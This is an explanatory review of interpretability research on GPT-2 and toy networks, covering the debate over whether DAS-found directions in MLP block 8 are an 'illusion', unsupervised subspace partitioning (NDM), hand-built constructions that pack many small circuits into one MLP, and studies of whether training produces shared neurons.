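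They used DAS to train one direction in the neurons of block 8 and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They tested the directions on new names, places and sentence templates. The model's preference is its score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, which averages about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A patch that removes 100% of this preference makes the two scores equal, and one that removes more gives the wrong name the higher score.

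| Patched at the last token | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All of MLP block 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in block 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| All of the residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing activations along the single direction in block 8 removes almost half of the preference for the right name, enough to lower odds of 33:1 to about 6:1, but seldom changes the final answer. Replacing all of the block's activations, including their component along that direction, slightly strengthens the preference.

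### Why one direction can do more than the whole block

GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per block but only 768 dimensions in its residual stream. The output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ therefore sends at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activations to zero. These dimensions form its null space, and the directions perpendicular to them form its row space. Activations can vary in the null space without affecting the rest of the model.

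Suppose $n$ is a unit vector in the null space along which the activations differ between A and B. Suppose $d$ is a perpendicular unit vector that would affect the answer, but along which A and B have the same value. Makelov and colleagues call $n$ disconnected and $d$ dormant. Patching along either one alone does nothing, because $W_{\text{out}}$ discards the change along $n$ and there is no change along $d$. But if $v = (n+d)/\sqrt2$, then

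$$v\cdot a_A - v\cdot a_B = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,n\cdot(a_A-a_B)$$

The patch adds this amount of $v$ to the activations, and since $W_{\text{out}}n=0$, the block's output changes by

$$\tfrac12\,\big[n\cdot(a_A-a_B)\big]\,W_{\text{out}}d$$

So the size of the change comes from $n$, which has no effect on the output, and its direction comes from $d$, which normally doesn't vary.

As a numerical example, suppose the activations are two-dimensional, with $n=(1,0)$ and $d=(0,1)$, and the block's output is the second coordinate times a vector $c$. Prompt A gives the activations (2, 0) and prompt B gives (−2, 0), so the output is zero on both. The two prompts differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along the diagonal $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $(4/\sqrt2)\,v = (2,2)$ to B's activations.

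| Patched from A into B | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 2) | 2c |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −2) | −2c |

The activations (0, 2) occur on neither prompt. The two diagonals have opposite effects, which cancel when both are patched.

In GPT-2 Small, the DAS direction in block 8 approximately fits this account. Its null-space part has length 0.65 and its row-space part 0.75, close to the equal mixture that gives the largest effect in theory. The null-space part separates the two kinds of prompt much better than the row-space part does. Patching along the row-space part alone removes only 13.5% of the preference, and patching along the null-space part removes none. Makelov and colleagues also tested a direction in the residual stream,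 where they replaced the row space with the directions that the name movers read. Keeping only the part of the residual-stream direction that lies in this space still removed 127.5% of the preference.

Patching a higher-dimensional subspace doesn't solve the problem. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace in block 8 removed 62% of the preference. When each of its directions was split into null-space and row-space parts, patching all 200 resulting directions removed only 17%. The effect is smaller because the patch no longer ties variation in the null space to changes in the row space.

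Directions of this kind probably exist in many blocks. The residual stream that a block reads already carries the circuit's signal, and the nonlinearity roughly preserves the separation between the two kinds of prompt, so some null-space direction will vary with the signal. Because $W_{\text{out}}$ has full rank, some combination of neurons will write to whatever direction the later heads read. Both facts hold regardless of what the block has learned. To check this, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in a block with random weights and added the resulting change to the output of the real block 8. This had a stronger effect than the original direction.

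They found the same pattern for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where patching along one direction could make the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They also showed that ROME, a method that edits a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to $W_{\text{out}}$, is roughly equivalent to intervening on one direction in layers 20 to 35. This would explain why such edits can work in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

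### The dispute over calling it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that directions with a null-space part are a normal feature of distributed representations, and that the row-space test can reject a good explanation.

Their example, a toy network from the original paper, multiplies a number $x$ by (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden values, then outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals $x$. The third unit appears to carry the number, but patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ works as well, even though it leaves the third unit unchanged. A patch from $x=5$ into $x=1$ along this direction changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 4 + 1 = 5. Makelov and colleagues treat the third unit as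 faithful to the computation and this direction as illusory. But the row-space part of the third unit's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along it gives an output of only 1.8.

That calculation uses a vector of length 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. If we rescale the vector, as Makelov and colleagues do in their code, the output is 5 again. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that it would enlarge it. The diagonal direction also gives 5 after the same procedure, so both directions pass the test with rescaling. The toy network shows that a direction built to be illusory can pass the test, but not that a faithful one fails it. The network is also a poor model of block 8, because replacing the network's whole hidden layer changes the output from 1 to 5.

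The broader argument about null spaces is sound. Natural activations vary in the null space too, so a direction that tracks a real signal will usually have a component there, and having one is only weak evidence against the direction. Makelov and colleagues give stronger evidence by showing that little of the effect remains without the null-space component and that the whole block has no such effect.

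Even this doesn't rule out that block 8 contains two meaningful directions whose contributions cancel, like the two diagonals in the table. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that rotating the toy network's hidden layer would swap the roles of the faithful and illusory directions. They consider cancellation in block 8 unlikely because strong contributions would have to cancel almost exactly. The random-weight experiment also suggests that we would have to posit such a pair in nearly every block between the heads that write a signal and the heads that read it. The same explanation would then apply whether or not a block had learned anything about the task, which is a good reason to distrust it.

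Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. They point out that removing half of a preference can mean very little, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but it applies less to the IOI result, where the model starts with odds of 33 to 1. They also regard the 4.2% rate of changed answers as a failure to find any structure. But Makelov and colleagues had already noted in the original paper that four heads write the position signal and three mainly read it, so a patch to one component could matter without changing the answer.

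The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger because that experiment trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The direction may therefore be overfitted and may only force one particular answer. The IOI test avoids this problem because it used held-out prompts.

When Wu and colleagues reran the IOI search, DAS produced the intended answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream after layer 8, but only 4% of the time in that layer's MLP neurons. The residual stream scored about 11% before layer 8, and the output of the layer's attention heads alone scored 48%, so the heads seem to supply most of the signal. Wu and colleagues conclude that the MLP activations hardly contain the position information. I think this is too strong, because the null-space part of the direction does separate the prompts. But both groups' results indicate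 that the layer 8 MLP contributes little to this step of IOI. A successful patch inside an MLP therefore can't establish that a circuit uses the patched subspace.

### Dividing activation space without labels

DAS needs a task and a hypothesis, and it searches for directions with an effect. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, instead divide the space using only the pattern of activations. Their method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), is based on the idea that a network can superpose features that never occur together with little interference. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "under", so the directions for those two features can overlap. Features that often occur together need perpendicular directions. A set of mutually exclusive features is like the possible values of one variable,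 and each variable should tend to get its own subspace.

A toy network was trained on 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time. The network gave features in the same group overlapping directions, but every direction in one group was perpendicular to every direction in the other. This separation weakened when each group was inactive 75% of the time, because features from different groups then rarely occurred together.

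To find such subspaces, NDM multiplies each activation vector $h_n$ by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates or reflects the space, and cuts the result into $S$ pieces $\hat h_n^{(1)},\dots,\hat h_n^{(S)}$. For each piece, it finds the nearest neighbour $n^*$ among the other activations. It then adjusts $R$ to make the distances to these neighbours small:

$$\min_R\ \frac1N\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|\hat h_n^{(s)}-\hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\big\|\quad\text{subject to } R^\top R=I$$

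Activations with the same value of a variable lie close together in a piece that contains only that variable. When a piece mixes two variables, a close neighbour has to match on both, so neighbour distances are larger. Minimising these distances is also justified because they roughly track entropy. A rotation leaves the entropy of the whole space unchanged, so lowering the entropy of the pieces makes them less dependent on one another. The pieces start at equal sizes, 32 dimensions each in GPT-2 Small, and NDM merges pairs that still share too much information.

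### Tests on known circuits

Huang and Hahn applied NDM to the residual stream of GPT-2 Small and patched each subspace separately. Four of their five tests change information in the IOI circuit. The fifth uses the Greater-than circuit, which completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In that circuit, attention heads bring the 32 to the last token, and MLP blocks 8 to 11 make the larger years more likely.

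They measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and approaches 1 if a single subspace has all of it. They consider values above 0.6 satisfactory. The strongest baseline forms subspaces by clustering SAE features.

| Information changed | Layer | NDM | Clustered SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous word (IOI) | 4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Position of the repeated name (IOI) | 6 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
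| Position of the repeated name (IOI) | 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Repeated name (IOI) | 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Starting year (Greater-than) | 9 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The two methods are nearly tied on these raw effects, with means of 0.69 and 0.68. NDM's reported advantage of 0.71 to 0.56 comes from also averaging in two versions that divide each effect by the subspace's dimension or variance. This adjustment is reasonable because one very large subspace could otherwise score well by containing everything. The other baselines, including principal components and random rotations, reached at most 0.38.

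Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 NDM settings using these same tests, so the figure of 0.71 is somewhat optimistic, but 22 of the settings beat 0.56. The effects can also be very uneven across subspaces. In the Greater-than test, patching one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid year by 29.7 percentage points, and no other subspace lowered it by more than 5.4.

The experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B tested whether two ways of answering a question could be separated. The prompt falsely states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then ends with the unfinished sentence "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can copy "Literature" from the context or recall "Physics" from training. Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name disrupts recall, and replacing only the first disrupts copying.

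Before patching, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the context answer about 60% of the time. Patching a 256-dimensional subspace in layer 11 from prompts that disrupt recall raised this to 100%, while patching it from prompts that disrupt copying had no effect. Another subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only copying. The Gemma model also had subspaces that mattered for one mechanism but had little effect on the other. With the baseline partitions, the effects on the two mechanisms tended to rise and fall together. This is decent evidence that the subspaces separate the two mechanisms. However, nobody has mapped the underlying circuits in detail, and the researchers again selected the best settings.

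### Could NDM reveal a shared subspace?

NDM could in principle show whether two circuits share a subspace, because it fixes its partition before anyone chooses a task. Researchers could patch the same subspaces on two tasks and see which ones matter for both. Huang and Hahn note that a subspace may legitimately serve both copying and recall. But their GPT-2 experiments don't make this comparison, because they test IOI in layers 4, 6 and 8 and Greater-than only in layer 9.

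They also partition the residual stream, not the neurons inside an MLP block. The Qwen and Gemma partitions come from just after the attention heads, so they describe the input to the next MLP block. Even if the two signals shared a subspace of that input, the block could still process them with different neurons.

NDM's subspaces are also perpendicular by construction, which is a problem when two circuits use partly overlapping planes. NDM must then either put both planes in one larger subspace or split at least one of them between subspaces. Two circuits that depend on the same 64-dimensional subspace may still use perpendicular directions within it. One subspace in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small responds to the repetition of fairly uncommon words and otherwise encodes the current word. Huang and Hahn suggest that the current word might be a default that the repetition signal overwrites, or that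 the partition might have mixed two subspaces. Finding two functions in any other NDM subspace would likewise leave it unclear whether they share that subspace or the partition mixed two.

Applying NDM to an MLP block's neurons would also bring back the null-space problem. Patching a subspace can create the effect that Makelov and colleagues describe if the subspace contains only one diagonal of a disconnected and dormant pair. NDM doesn't search for such directions, but its objective doesn't exclude them.

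### Evidence for a shared MLP subspace

In GPT-2 Small, the Greater-than circuit uses MLP block 8, but the IOI circuit apparently makes little use of it. DAS can still find a direction in block 8 that affects IOI. If that direction overlapped with one used for Greater-than, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the two circuits share a subspace of the block.

We first need evidence that each circuit uses its proposed subspace. Patching the subspace should work on held-out prompts, and it should keep most of its effect after we remove the null-space part and rescale the remaining vectors to unit length. Patching the whole block should have a similar effect, unless independent evidence shows that a second contribution cancels the subspace's effect. Identifying what writes the signal and what reads it also helps. Makelov and colleagues found that only the S-inhibition heads wrote a position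 signal to the residual-stream direction they studied. That direction had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention was most sensitive.

The parts of the two subspaces that $W_{\text{out}}$ passes on must then overlap more than chance would predict. For random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 3,072-neuron activation space, about 2% of the squared length of a vector in one would lie in the other. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a fair control should match the original subspaces in variance as well as dimension.

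Finally, the overlap should matter for both tasks. For each task, patching the shared part from one prompt into another should change the answer as predicted, and patching a matched control subspace should have much less effect. This would establish a shared subspace but not a shared algorithm. To test for a shared algorithm, one could patch the value from a prompt of the first task into a prompt of the second. If the second task's answer changes as predicted, the circuits probably use the same variable. If the patch instead damages performance generally, that would be more consistent with interference.

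None of these three studies provides this evidence. The two IOI studies examine one task in a block that contributes little to that task, and Huang and Hahn test subspaces of the residual stream.

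## Packing many small networks into one MLP

The dispute over block 8 is hard to settle because GPT-2's weights came from training, so nobody knows for certain which directions its circuits use. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting an MLP's weights themselves, so that they know exactly which circuits share which neurons. Such constructions prove that one MLP can run more circuits than it could if each circuit had its own neurons, but they don't show that training produces such networks.

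### The AND of every pair of features

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, ask how many neurons an MLP needs to compute the logical AND of every pair of $m$ features. Each feature is 0 or 1, and at most $s$ of them are 1 on any input. A single ReLU neuron can compute one AND, since $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons.

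The construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. The neuron is active whenever at least two features in its subset are present. To check whether features $k$ and $\ell$ are both present, one averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both. If both features are present, all of these neurons are active. If only $k$ is present, each is active only if its subset contains another feature that is present.

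Sparsity makes such accidents rare. With $d$ neurons, each neuron's subset includes any given feature with probability $p=\log^2 m/\sqrt d$. About $p^2d=\log^4m$ neurons then have subsets containing a given pair, and only a fraction $p$ of these subsets also contain a given third feature, so when few features are present, few neurons in the group are active by accident and the average stays near 0. If half the features were present on every input, almost every neuron would always be active, and the average would carry no information about the pair.

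Hänni and colleagues count an AND as computed if a linear readout gives its value to within a small error $\varepsilon$. A weaker definition would require only that some threshold separate true from false, which would allow the gap between them to be arbitrarily narrow. They show that two features can be separable in this weaker sense even though no MLP layer can make their AND separable.

The number of neurons needed depends on how the features arrive:

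| Task | Neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| All pairs, each input feature on its own neuron | constant |
| All pairs, input features in superposition | $m^{1/2}$ |
| Many layers of logic gates, $m$ per layer | $m^{2/3}$ |

The paper's abstract gives $m^{2/3}$ for the pairwise task too, but its theorem for that task needs only $m^{1/2}$. The larger figure comes from deep networks, where errors could grow exponentially from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues prevent this by following each AND layer with an error-correction layer, which outputs the same features with less interference. They mention weak evidence of similar error correction in GPT-2 Small, whose output barely changes when its activations move a short distance.

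The logarithmic factors are too large to ignore at realistic sizes. The construction in the proof for inputs on their own neurons uses on the order of $\log^8m/\varepsilon^2$ neurons. With natural logarithms and a constant factor of 1, that is over 5 million neurons for 1,000 features even at $\varepsilon=1$, ten times as many as the obvious solution uses. For an error of 0.1, the construction saves neurons only above roughly 400,000 features. A different construction might need fewer neurons, but the proof doesn't show that an MLP of ordinary size would benefit.

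### Why readable outputs are not the same as circuits

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs readable. They conclude that finding a concept with a linear probe is weak evidence that a model uses it. For the same reason, the number of functions readable from a layer can't be the number of circuits in it.

A layer of width $m^{1/2}$ has only about $m$ input weights, yet about $m^2/2$ ANDs can be read from it. This is possible because "every pair" is a fixed list, so the weights don't have to encode which ANDs to compute. If the network must compute a chosen set of gates and pass on only those, the weights do have to encode the choice, and the capacity is much smaller. Hänni and colleagues estimate it at roughly the square of the width.

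*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two constructions of this more demanding kind. The deep networks of Hänni and colleagues compute about $d^{1.5}$ gates per layer and keep every feature linearly readable. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), reach nearly $d^2$ by applying a threshold after each stage.

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) describe a simplified version in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. Each AND has a set of neurons, called its code, and both of its inputs connect to exactly those neurons. Each neuron in the code computes the AND separately, and a later layer can average the results.

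In an example with four neurons, each AND's code is a pair of neurons. There are six possible pairs, so six ANDs, with twelve inputs in total, can each have a different code. Each neuron has a bias of −1 and belongs to three codes.

| Inputs present | Neurons 1 to 4 | Code {1, 2} | Code {1, 3} | Code {3, 4} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs of {1, 2} | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| One of {1, 2}, one of {1, 3} | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
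| Both of {1, 2}, one of {1, 3} | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1½ | 1 | 0 |

A threshold of ¾ gives the right answer for all six ANDs as long as at most two inputs are present. It can fail with three inputs, as in the last row, where the AND with code {1, 3} wrongly appears to be true. Longer codes would help. If each code had ten neurons and any two codes shared at most one, the ½ in the first row would become 1/10.

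### From logic gates to small networks

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended this idea from logic gates to whole networks. They proposed that one large network could run many small ones if only a few were active on any given input. But they miscalculated how errors pass through several layers, and the errors in their framework grow too fast. A revised construction limits the errors by controlling which neurons the small networks share.

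The revised construction starts with $T$ small MLPs, called circuits, each with $L$ layers of $d$ neurons. The large MLP also has $L$ layers, with $D$ neurons each, where $D$ is smaller than $Td$. At most $z$ circuits are active on any input, and all the neurons of an inactive circuit should be zero. The construction omits the residual stream for simplicity.

1. **Spreading.** The construction divides each large layer into $d$ groups. It copies the first neuron of every circuit onto $S$ large neurons in the first group, the second neuron onto $S$ large neurons in the second group, and so on. Two neurons of the same circuit therefore never share a large neuron. This matters because they are often active together.
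2. **Limiting overlap.** Within each group, two circuits may have at most one large neuron in common. The construction also reshuffles the assignment at every layer, so that the same circuits don't keep disturbing each other.
3. **Reading and writing.** The next layer recovers each small neuron's value by averaging its $S$ copies, applies the circuit's own weights, and writes the results to new sets of $S$ neurons.

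Under the overlap rule, an active circuit contributes at most $1/S$ of its signal to another circuit's average. If two circuits shared all $S$ neurons, each would receive the other's full signal, and later layers couldn't determine which one was active. An inactive circuit may overlap with all $z$ active ones and receive up to $z/S$ in total, so $S$ has to be well above $z$.

The weight matrix of the large network is a sum over the circuits:

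$$W=\sum_{t=1}^{T}E_t\,w_t\,U_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the $d\times d$ weight matrix of circuit $t$, $U_t$ averages the copies in the previous layer, and $E_t$ writes to the copies in the next. The large network's weights are therefore the sum of the small networks' weights, each embedded in a larger matrix. This holds from the second layer on. In the first layer, the designer can choose an input format that makes the weights trivial.

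Because the terms of the sum are known, a network like this could be used to test parameter decomposition. The correct decomposition has $T$ parts, each of rank at most $d$. Looking at individual weights wouldn't reveal these parts, because one entry of $W$ can contain contributions from several circuits.

### How errors pass from layer to layer

In the first layer, the only errors come from active circuits spilling into others. For an inactive circuit, this error is typically about $\sqrt{zd/D}$ times the size of the signal.

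The second layer has a worse problem. An inactive circuit should contain zeros, but it now contains a little of another circuit's signal. Its weights are still part of $W$, so the large network processes this noise like any other input, and some of the result ends up in the active circuits. All $T$ circuits can contribute, however few are active. By layer $l$, the error in an active circuit is about

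$$\sqrt{(l-1)\,\frac{zTd^2}{D^2}}$$

Even this slow growth depends on the ReLUs blocking most of the noise. When a circuit is inactive, a small disturbance must not push its neurons above their thresholds. Large neurons that serve only inactive circuits then remain at zero, and noise can get through only where an active circuit has turned on a neuron. Otherwise, errors would grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{Td/D}$ per layer, which is more than 1 whenever the circuits don't fit side by side.

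The protection works only if each circuit uses a small share of the neurons, since a neuron that lets a signal through also lets noise through. This suggests that trained networks that compute in superposition over several layers should also have circuits with few neurons each, unless they suppress noise in some other way. Their neurons could still be active often, because two neurons can form the function $\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(x-1)$, which is flat below 0 and above 1 and so can block noise even when both are active. The MLP neurons of GPT-2 are active about 20% of the time, far more often than neurons in the packing construction.

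The noise from inactive circuits first reaches the active ones in layer 2. It doesn't affect a toy model with a single computing layer unless the experimenter adds noise to the inputs, so the toy model's solution may not work in deeper networks.

### How many circuits fit

The average error stays small only if $zTd^2/D^2$ is small. The number of circuits can therefore grow in proportion to $D^2/d^2$, not just $D/d$. Each circuit has $d^2$ weights per layer and the large network has $D^2$, so the circuits can't have more parameters in total than the large network. This limit makes sense for independent circuits, because the large network has to store the information in all of their weights. Circuits that perform similar functions could share some of that information.

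The overlap rule imposes a tighter limit. Any two large neurons in a group can appear together in only one circuit, and each circuit uses up $S(S-1)/2$ such pairs. Since a group has $D/d$ neurons,

$$T\le\frac{\frac Dd\left(\frac Dd-1\right)}{S(S-1)}$$

If $S$ has to grow in proportion to $z$, this allows only about $D^2/(z^2d^2)$ circuits. For a large layer of 1,000 neurons and circuits of width 4, the limits are:

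| Limit | Circuits |
|---|---|
| Side by side, no shared neurons | 250 |
| Overlap rule with $S=6$ | 2,075 |
| Parameter count | 62,500 |

At the parameter limit, the circuits have 62,500 × 16 = 1,000,000 weights per layer, as many as the large network. Giving every small neuron six copies rules out almost all of this capacity, and the overlap rule doesn't guarantee that the remaining 2,075 circuits would work well together.

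### A test with 557 rotations

In a hand-coded network with these dimensions, the noise quickly becomes a problem. The network has 557 circuits, with 2,228 small neurons in total. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle, five times in a row.

Plain rotations don't meet the construction's requirements, because a rotation turns a small noise vector into another small noise vector instead of zero. Each circuit therefore also has a switch $\alpha$, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if not. If $R$ is the rotation, each layer computes

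$$x'=\text{ReLU}(Rx+2\alpha-1)-\alpha,\qquad \alpha'=\text{ReLU}(2\alpha-0.5)-\text{ReLU}(2\alpha-1.5)$$

When $\alpha=1$ and $x$ has length at most 1, $Rx+1$ has no negative entries, so the result is $Rx$. When $\alpha=0$, the ReLU's input is about −1, so its output stays at 0 despite small disturbances. The formula for $\alpha'$ restores the switch to exactly 0 or 1 if its error is below ¼.

Always guessing a zero vector gives an error of 1. With one active circuit, the average circuit does better than this for the first four rotations, but not the fifth. The error formula without its constant factors gives only about 0.19 at the fifth rotation. The worst of the 557 circuits beats the zero guess for only two rotations. With two active circuits, the worst circuit beats it for only one rotation, and with three, at least one circuit fails to beat it even at the first.

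The theory underestimates the errors because it doesn't account for noise activating additional neurons, which let in more noise and so activate still more neurons. The estimates seem to hold only when $Td^2/D^2$ is below about 0.004. For this network, that means fewer than 250 circuits, which would have fit side by side anyway. If the same threshold applied to a layer of 10,000 neurons, it would allow 25,000 circuits where 2,500 fit side by side. The advantage of superposition therefore grows with width, but this general-purpose method gives little or no advantage at 1,000 neurons.

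Other methods may do better, particularly for specific tasks. This network could, for example, copy the switches from layer to layer instead of recomputing them. Language models might also avoid the difficulty with shallower or less independent circuits. Two facts with the answer "Paris" don't need separate look-up circuits if later layers use only the answer. Their shared neurons would then reflect a common function rather than packing.

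### One active circuit and no error

If exactly one circuit is active, it is possible to reach $D^2/d^2$ circuits without any error. *ping pong computation in superposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does this by dividing $D$ neurons into $D/d$ slots of $d$ neurons each and assigning every circuit an ordered pair of slots $(i,j)$. The circuit's activations move from slot $i$ to slot $j$, then back to slot $i$, and so on. A step from $i$ to $j$ works as follows:

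1. Slot $i$ contains the activations $x$, and all other slots contain zeros. Separate neurons record the values of $i$ and $j$.
2. The weights from slot $i$ to slot $j$ are those of circuit $(i,j)$. The weights from slot $i$ to the other slots belong to other circuits, and they also process $x$.
3. The neurons that record $j$ send a large negative input to every slot except $j$. The ReLUs then set all the unwanted results to zero.
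4. The neurons that record $i$ supply the circuit's biases, so slot $j$ receives exactly what the small network would have computed.

Recording $i$ takes $D/d$ neurons, one for each slot, because the biases depend on it. A binary code is enough for $j$, which only has to select a slot. The total width is

$$D+\frac Dd+\left\lceil\log_2\frac Dd\right\rceil$$

and the network needs two extra layers to load the input and unload the output. For $D=1024$ and $d=8$, there are 128 slots and 128² = 16,384 circuits in a layer of 1,159 neurons. The circuits' weights and biases would take up 88% of the large layer's parameters. The post reports a successful test with this many circuits, but in an earlier version with 1,280 neurons and only one circuit layer.

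The post favors exact solutions because neural networks can amplify small errors enormously, which makes it hard to turn an asymptotic guarantee into concrete numbers. This is a reasonable concern given what happened to the rotations. But the exact construction allows only one active circuit and doesn't directly extend to more.

A commenter on *Ping pong computation in superposition* raises a problem with measuring capacity this way. If the designer can choose any input format for each circuit, the input could contain a description of the circuit's weights. The large network could then be a general-purpose emulator that stores none of the circuits. The ping pong network does store the circuits in its own weights, but comparisons of capacity should still fix the input format in advance. The commenter suggests using the circuit's input plus a short code that identifies the circuit.

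### Eight circuits in one rank-one matrix

With $d=1$ and $D=8$, the ping pong construction gives 64 circuits, each with a single weight per layer, in layers of 8 + 8 + 3 = 19 neurons. A matrix's rank alone therefore can't determine how many mechanisms it contains.

For a step from $i$ to $j$, the weights between slots form an 8 × 8 matrix, in which column $i$ and row $j$ contain the weight of circuit $(i,j)$. Each neuron serves several circuits, but each of these 64 weights belongs to only one. Leaving the biases aside, one could split the matrix into:

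- 64 single entries, one for each circuit
- 8 columns, each with the eight circuits that share an origin neuron
- 8 rows, each with the eight circuits that share a target neuron

Every piece in each of these splits has rank one, and the pieces of each split add up to the original matrix. When circuit (3, 5) is active, its own entry is enough to compute the right output. Column 3 is also enough, because the ReLUs discard what it writes to the other slots, and so is row 5, because all slots except 3 contain zeros. Each split therefore needs exactly one piece per input. A method that looks only for low-rank pieces, few of them needed at a time, would not favor the 64 circuits over the eight columns. An extra penalty on pieces that are needed on many inputs could make it favor the circuits, since column 3 is needed eight times as often as one of its entries if all circuits are equally common.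 Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) include a frequency penalty in their parameter decomposition method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

The same column could also be a single mechanism. If nothing suppressed the other slots, it would copy one number to eight places, scaling each copy differently, and later layers might use all eight together. Whether the column contains one mechanism or eight depends on which of its outputs the network uses on the same input, and the column's weights alone don't determine that.

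## Whether training produces shared neurons

The packing constructions use hand-chosen weights, so they don't show whether training finds similar solutions. Three papers have tested this on versions of the same toy network with 50 neurons. The first found apparent sharing, the second traced the effect to a flaw in the setup, and the third changed the setup and found sharing. Stefan Heimersheim coauthored all three, so the researchers were partly correcting their own work.

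### 100 functions and 50 neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues built the original network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) to test a parameter decomposition method. It has 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of which are zero on any one example. For each input $x_i$, it should output $x_i+\text{ReLU}(x_i)$. A fixed random matrix gives each input its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. An MLP block with 50 neurons reads from the stream and adds to it, and the transposed matrix reads out the results. The residual connection already carries $x_i$, so the block apparently only has to supply the 100 ReLUs.

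The trained network had a lower mean squared error than a naive solution that gives one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignores the other 50. To see which neurons the network used, Braun and colleagues multiplied how strongly each neuron reads a feature by how strongly it writes to that feature's output. Several neurons contributed to each function, and the same neuron contributed to several functions.

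This looked like computation in superposition, but they called it "compressed computation". They suspected that the solution might depend less on sparsity than superposition should, but couldn't determine from their experiments whether it did.

### The mixing matrix

The residual connection doesn't return the inputs exactly. Random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space are not quite perpendicular, and two of them typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in either direction. When one input equals 1, the residual connection therefore adds roughly ±0.03 to each of the other 99 outputs, which should be zero. The MLP has to correct these errors as well as compute the ReLUs, so its actual target is

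$$y=\text{ReLU}(x)+Mx,\qquad M=I-W_EW_E^\top$$

where the rows of $W_E$ are the input directions. The mixing matrix $M$ adds a little of every input to every other input's target.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, trained an MLP directly on this target so that they could vary $M$ while keeping the ReLU task the same. The naive solution has an error of about 0.083 per feature on the ReLU task, and the original network reached about 0.06. A random symmetric $M$ of the right size reproduced the original result almost exactly. With $M=0$, the trained network no longer beat the naive solution. As they increased $M$ from zero, the loss at first fell almost linearly.

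Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the network needs mixing to implement a good solution to the ReLU task or only to find one during training. They trained a network with mixing, then removed the mixing and continued training. The loss immediately rose to the naive level or above, so the solution depended on the mixing itself.

The neurons' weights were also evidence of $M$'s role. The directions they read from and wrote to lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace spanned by the eigenvectors of $M$ with positive eigenvalues, which are the directions along which mixing adds to the signal. Bhagat and colleagues derived weights from $M$ without training, and these beat the naive solution over a range of mixing strengths. The derived weights did worse than the trained ones and differed from them in some respects, so the account of the mechanism is incomplete, though the evidence that mixing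 caused the gain is much stronger.

### Why squared error doesn't reward sharing

A smaller example shows why mixing helps and why the choice of loss matters. Suppose there are two features and one neuron, and exactly one feature is active, with value 1, so the correct output is (1, 0) or (0, 1). A neuron dedicated to the first feature gives the correct output half the time and misses the second feature completely the other half. A shared neuron reads both features and writes ½ to both outputs, so each output is always wrong by ½.

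Mixing of 0.1 changes the correct outputs to (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1). The shared neuron can now write 0.55 to both outputs and be off by only 0.45 on each.

| Neuron | Mixing | Squared error | Fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Shared | 0 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| Dedicated | 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| Shared | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.082 |

Without mixing, the two solutions have equal squared error. With mixing, sharing has the lower squared error, because mixing makes the targets for the two features resemble each other. Raising errors to the fourth power favors sharing even without mixing, since two errors of ½ then add much less to the loss than an occasional error of 1.

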